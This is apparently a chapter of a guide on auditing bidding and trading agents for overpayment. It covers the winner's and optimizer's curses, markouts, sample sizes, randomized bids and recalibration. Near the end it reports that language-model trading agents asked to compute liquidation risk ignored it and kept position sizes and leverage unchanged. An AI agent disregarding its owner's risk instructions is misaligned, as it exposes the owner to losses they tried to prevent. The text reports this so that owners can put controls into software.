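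| Measure | Separate estimate for each ad | Model trained on all ads |
|---|---|---|
| Relative calibration | 1.2456 | 1.1588 |
| Relative calibration, weighted by bid | 1.2972 | 1.1670 |

With separate estimates, the system overrated top-ranked ads by about 25 percent relative to random ones. Training on all ads removed about a third of that excess, or 44 percent when ads are weighted by bid. Like shrinkage, the model probably helps because it uses evidence from similar ads when an ad has few showings.

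The error also affected prices. For each click, the winning advertiser pays the runner-up's bid times the runner-up's estimated click rate, divided by its own estimated click rate. If the system overestimates the winner's click rate, it charges too little. In a simulation by Suzumura and Abe, two ads had equal bids and true click rates of 5 percent. The average price was 6.6 percent too low after 5,000 showings of each ad and 3.4 percent too low after 20,000. When the second ad's true rate was 4 percent, the discount disappeared, because noise rarely changed the ranking.

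In the live test, the model raised the value of clicks to advertisers by 4.3 percent and advertisers' costs by 5.9 percent. Advertisers therefore paid about 1.5 percent more per unit of value, which is consistent with the system undercharging them less. The 4.3 percent figure assumes that advertisers bid in proportion to what clicks are worth to them.

Suzumura and Abe call the reduction in bias drastic, but an excess of 16 percent is still large, and they give no confidence intervals. They also report only the quotient of the two ratios, whereas an auditor should report both ratios. A quotient above 1 can mean that the system overrates its top ads or that it underrates the random ones. The second is plausible here because an ad with an unlucky start is rarely shown again, so its estimate stays too low.

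### Telling the causes apart

Few owners can afford enough random deals for every question, so the rest of the diagnosis relies on patterns in the agent's ordinary purchases. A regression can look for several patterns at once:

realised value = a + b × estimate + c × number of rivals + d × margin of victory

If the estimates already allow for everything, a, c and d are zero and b is 1. For the raw estimates in the machine example, b is one half and a is $5,000. An auditor who instead regressed the estimate on the realised value over all 100 machines would get a slope of 1, because the errors are pure noise, and would see nothing wrong.

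Including the estimate in the regression helps separate the optimizer's curse from the winner's curse. Picking from 1,000 machines instead of 10 produces larger overestimates, but only because the top estimate is higher. A machine estimated at $13,000 is worth $11,500 on average in either case. In a common-value auction, the number of rivals matters even among wins with the same estimate. In the earlier test with normal errors, an item estimated at $100 was worth $89.71 on average after a win against three rivals and $84.61 after a win against nine.

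If an item is worth the same to all bidders, a wider margin of victory also suggests a larger overestimate. Suppose the agent has one rival, whose estimates are as noisy as its own, and both bid the same amount below their estimates. If the agent estimates $100 and wins by $10, the rival's estimate was $90, and the best guess of the item's value is the midpoint, $95. If the agent wins by $30, the best guess is $85. With a purely private value, the margin would make no difference once the auditor had allowed for the agent's estimate.

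A counterparty may exploit an agent without affecting its calibration. The seller who learned to refuse five offers sold the agent a machine that really was worth $10,000, so the ratio was 1.00. But the agent's profit fell from $1,000 to zero. The auditor should therefore also track value minus price for each counterparty, from the first deal to the latest.

| Cause | Where overpayment grows | Truly random deals | Further check |
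|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's curse | More options considered | Ratio near 1 | Disappears among deals with the same estimate |
| Winner's curse | More rivals, wider margin of victory | Ratio near 1 | Remains among wins with the same estimate |
| Adverse selection | Certain counterparties | Ratio near 1 | Prices move against the agent after its trades |
| Exploitation | Later deals with the same counterparty | Ratio near 1 | Profit recovers with new counterparties |
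| Plain bias | Equal everywhere | Ratio above 1 | Similar error in every kind of deal |

These patterns can mislead when several conditions change at once. For example, an agent may see more listings in months when prices are falling, which makes longer lists appear to cause larger losses. The owner can find out whether they do by randomly choosing whether to show the agent 10 or 100 listings.

### Markouts

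A trading agent doesn't have to wait for a resale to measure adverse selection, because markouts can reveal it within seconds or minutes. Zhai (2026), in *Public Trader Identity*, uses the formula

markout = 10,000 × q × (midpoint ten seconds later − midpoint just before)/midpoint just before

Here q is +1 if the counterparty bought and −1 if it sold, and the midpoint is halfway between the best bid and ask. The markout is in basis points (hundredths of a percent) and is positive when the price moved against whoever posted the quote. Suppose the midpoint is $100.00 and someone buys from the agent at $100.02. If the midpoint is $100.05 ten seconds later, the markout is 5 basis points. The agent earned 2 basis points on the spread but lost 5 on the price move, for a net loss of 3.

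Zhai applied this to Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes a lasting pseudonymous address, or wallet, for every order. Zhai scored 2,314 wallets, each with at least 100 orders, on ten days of trading in July 2026 and checked the ranking on the next ten days, finding a rank correlation of 0.52 between the two periods. Adjusted markouts in the second period were flat across the bottom 75% of wallets, then rose to 3.11 basis points in the top 5%. The average gap between bid and ask on these three markets was 0.20 to 0.62 basis points, so a quoting agent would lose heavily to a few wallets and little to most others.

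The highest-scoring tenth of wallets had an average markout of 1.25 basis points after half a second and 2.11 after ten seconds, and it was still high after five minutes. If their orders had moved the price only briefly, the markout would have fallen back. But a bad markout doesn't prove that a counterparty has private information. One person may also use several wallets.

*Detecting Toxic Flow* (2023) recommends predicting the risk of each trade from market conditions instead of labelling clients, because a client who knows nothing can still make a trade that hurts the broker if the price happens to move. Over hundreds of trades, chance largely averages out, as Zhai's second period indicates, but market conditions are the better guide for a client with only a few trades.

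An agent should record markouts at several horizons. According to Law360, amended American rules require monthly reports on trade execution to use horizons of 50 milliseconds, one second, 15 seconds, one minute and five minutes. Longer horizons capture information that takes longer to affect prices, but they add noise. If price changes are independent over time, a five-minute markout has 30 times the variance of a ten-second one, so measuring an effect of the same size takes 30 times as many trades.

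### How many deals an audit needs

Let s be the standard deviation of outcomes around the forecast and d the overestimate to detect, both as fractions of value. For a test at 5 percent significance with 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real overestimate of that size, the number of wins is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

If outcomes vary by 50 percent of value, detecting a 5 percent overestimate takes 7.84 × 100 = 784 wins. Comparing chosen deals with random ones takes about twice as many, or 1,568 in each group, because both averages are noisy. If the log already contains 10,000 chosen deals, about 850 random ones are enough.

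The number of deals needed to detect an overestimate depends heavily on how much outcomes vary. In the machine example, resale values vary around the corrected forecast by only about 7 percent of the average, so about 16 purchases would be enough to detect a 5 percent overestimate. Clicks vary much more, because each showing produces one click or none. At a click rate of 5 percent, the same test takes about 60,000 showings.

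Deals made on the same day often do well or badly together. If the agent makes 20 purchases a day and the results of any two on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the number of wins needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, from 784 to about 2,270. Barton and colleagues allowed for this by treating each day's trades as a cluster. After checking which calendar days the trades fell on, they had also retracted two claims that a particular group of agents was the only profitable one.

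An auditor who checks many counterparties will flag some honest ones by chance. Among 200 honest counterparties, about ten will fail a one-sided test at 5 percent significance. Picking out the worst results reintroduces the optimizer's curse, so the auditor should check each suspicion against later trades, as Zhai did. The auditor should also decide in advance how many deals to test, because repeating the test every week until a result is significant produces many more false alarms.

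### Random bids and their cost

A bidder can randomize its bids but not which auctions it wins. Waisman, Nair and colleagues (2021) explain in *Online Causal Inference for Advertising in Real-Time Bidding Auctions* why comparing wins with losses can still give the wrong answer when bids are random. Winning also depends on rivals' bids, which aren't randomized and may depend on what the item is worth.

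Suppose an ad raises every user's spending by $2. Half the users are keen shoppers, for whom the highest rival bids more.

| User | Highest rival bid | Spending without the ad | Spending with the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | $5 | $10 | $12 |
| Casual | $1 | $2 | $4 |

The agent bids $3 or $6 at random. At $3 it wins only the casual users, and at $6 it wins everyone. Users spend an average of $6.67 when the agent wins and $10 when it loses, so the ad appears to reduce spending by $3.33.

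Comparing the two bids gives the right answer. Users average $8 when the agent bids $6 and $7 when it bids $3. The higher bid raises the win rate by 50 percentage points, so the effect per extra win is $1 divided by 0.5, or $2. Waisman and colleagues credit Lewis and Wong with proposing random bids for this purpose. The result applies only to auctions that the higher bid wins and the lower bid loses, which are the ones that matter when an agent considers raising its bid.

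The same calculation works in a common-value auction. In the $100 example with three rivals, raising the bid from $88 to $92 increases the share of auctions won from 25 to about 42 percent. The extra items are worth about $96 each, but the agent also pays $4 more for the items it would have won anyway, so its profit falls by $0.34 per auction. Lowering the bid from $88 to $84 reduces profit by $0.24 per auction, because the agent misses profitable purchases. A test of 1,000 auctions, half at $92 and half at $84, would cost about $290.

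To reduce this cost, Waisman and colleagues use an adaptive method that, while still learning, shifts auctions towards the bids that look most profitable. They simulated second-price auctions for an ad with a true effect of 1, with 5,000 auctions in each run. Splitting the auctions evenly among three to ten bids gave a typical error of about 0.08 in the estimated effect. Their adaptive method had a typical error of 0.04 to 0.08 and lost the least money. A standard adaptive algorithm that learned about each bid separately had errors of 0.14 to 0.18.

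The simulated data matched the method's assumptions, including that rivals' bids carry no information about the ad's effect beyond what the agent already knows. That amounts to assuming private values. The direct comparison between bids doesn't need this assumption, so it is the better choice for an owner who suspects a winner's curse.

### Missing, late and outdated results

An agent that bids well can lack comparable data from the auctions it wins and loses. *The (Marginal) Value of a Search Ad* (2026) points out that measuring an ad's effect requires outcomes with and without the ad, but a good bidder tends to win where the effect is large and lose where it is small. Existing bidding datasets usually make this worse by omitting what users did when the bidder lost, so *Joint Value Estimation and Bidding in Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) had to use artificial data. After losing an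 auction, the agent should record the user's later purchases or, if it was bidding on a machine, the machine's resale price.

Prices from lost second-price auctions can also be missing. *Scalable Bid Landscape Forecasting in Real-time Bidding* (Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this with censored regression, which fits a price distribution to won and lost auctions together. The method scores how likely the observed price was in each won auction, and how likely the price was to exceed the agent's bid in each lost one.

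The answer depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. In one slice of data from the Chinese bidding platform iPinYou, the visible prices peaked at 75, but 61 percent of prices were above the highest bid. A normal curve fitted to this slice had its centre at 350. Ghosh and colleagues therefore use a mixture of several curves, but no method can learn the distribution of prices above the highest bid from the data. Google provides this missing price information by reporting the lowest winning bid, but not what the lost item was worth.

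When outcomes take a long time to arrive, the first ones may be the best. Suppose the agent forecasts $11,000 for each of 100 machines. In the first month, 60 sell for an average of $11,000, so the ratio of forecast to sale price is 1.00. The other 40 eventually sell for $9,000, which raises the ratio to 1.08. The auditor should wait until nearly every machine bought in a given month has sold, or value the unsold ones at current prices.

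A poor result may also come from selling badly. In the second fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, 43 percent of positions were up by at least 3 percent at some point within 24 hours, but about half of those closed at a loss. Recording each position's value at a fixed time, as well as the final proceeds, makes it possible to judge the purchase separately from the sale.

A general fall in prices during an audit makes every forecast look too high, so the random deals should come from the same weeks as the chosen ones. Fees can change too. In that fleet's simulated accounts, the fee went from 4.5 to 14.5 and then to 5.5 hundredths of a percent per trade. The researchers recalculated all results at the final rate and found a loss of about $217,000. The loss would still have been $148,000 without any fees, so fees were not the main cause.

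### Why recalibrating on past wins can fail

Scaling the agent's estimates to match the average outcome of its past wins can leave them too high, because new estimates lead to new bids, which win different deals. Suppose the agent offers $10,000 for machines whose sellers know their resale value, and receives machines worth about $9,200 on average. If it then offers $9,200, it receives machines worth about $8,630, and if it offers $8,630, it receives machines worth about $8,180. Each correction is too small because it is based on machines sold at the previous, higher offer.

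*On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) gives an example in which the predicted click rate never settles. Showing an ad costs $1, and a search engine shows every ad whose bid times predicted click rate is at least $1. Two ads share one prediction. Users click the first ad 70 percent of the time, and its advertiser bids $4 per click. They click the second 10 percent of the time, and its advertiser bids $2 per click.

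If the prediction is 0.7, both ads appear and the observed click rate is 0.4. The engine then lowers the prediction to 0.4, so only the first ad appears, and the observed rate is 0.7. The engine raises the prediction to 0.7 and the cycle starts again. The second ad loses an average of $0.80 each time it appears. More data wouldn't help, because the observed rates are already exact.

McMahan and Muralidharan proved that recalibration works if the bid and the search query add no information about click rates beyond the prediction. A bidding agent can meet a similar condition if its estimate accounts for everything that affects which deals it gets, such as the number of rivals and its own bid. If it doesn't meet that condition, the owner should make small changes and measure the ratio again after each one.

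Past wins can also differ from the options the agent now considers. In *Calibration Matters*, Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) tested this on click data from the advertising company Criteo, which they altered so that the test ads had lower click rates than the training ads. Predictions for the top 2 percent of ads were 3.2 percent too high. Four standard recalibration methods left errors of 1.6 to 2.3 percent.

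Their own method trains the model twice and measures how much the two versions disagree. It then moves each prediction towards the average of all current candidates, keeping a share of its distance from that average equal to

1 − variance from disagreement/variance of predictions among candidates

This method is shrinkage with an estimated weight. It doesn't change the ranking or require outcomes from the new candidates. Used alone, it left an error of −0.4 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Added to the standard methods, it reduced their errors to between 0.9 and 1.6 percent. Two versions trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, and this method can't detect them, so the owner still needs some random deals.

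### What to change

If the random deals show a bias, the owner should correct it first by subtracting the average error on those deals from every estimate, because the bias distorts the other measurements. If overpayment grows with the number of options after that correction, the remedy is shrinkage or a model that pools data from similar items. Buying from shorter lists would also reduce the overestimate, but it would lead to worse purchases.

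If overpayment grows with the number of rivals, the agent should subtract from its estimate the average overestimate for auctions with that many rivals, and then its profit margin. If the losses come from certain counterparties, it should quote them wider spreads and smaller quantities, or require an inspection. If its terms get worse with each repeat deal, it needs the defences against exploitation described earlier, such as a loss limit for each counterparty. If its estimates are accurate but it still overpays new counterparties, the fault is probably in how it turns an estimate into a bid, and a simple calculator can do that step instead.

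The owner should put these corrections into the software that places the orders, because instructions to a language model may have no effect. Barton and colleagues describe an attempt to make agents more careful by having them calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position. The agents that stated this figure took positions of the same size as before, and the exchange forcibly closed 5.8 percent of their positions, compared with 1.2 percent for the others. The agents also ignored risk when they chose how much to borrow. The median position was five times the money behind it in both calm and volatile markets.

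The owner should assign each auction at random to either the old rule or the new one. If profit per auction has a standard deviation of $3, detecting an improvement of $0.30 takes about 1,570 auctions under each rule. The owner should count the auctions that each rule loses or declines, because a rule that bids less will usually have a better calibration ratio even if it passes up most of the profit.
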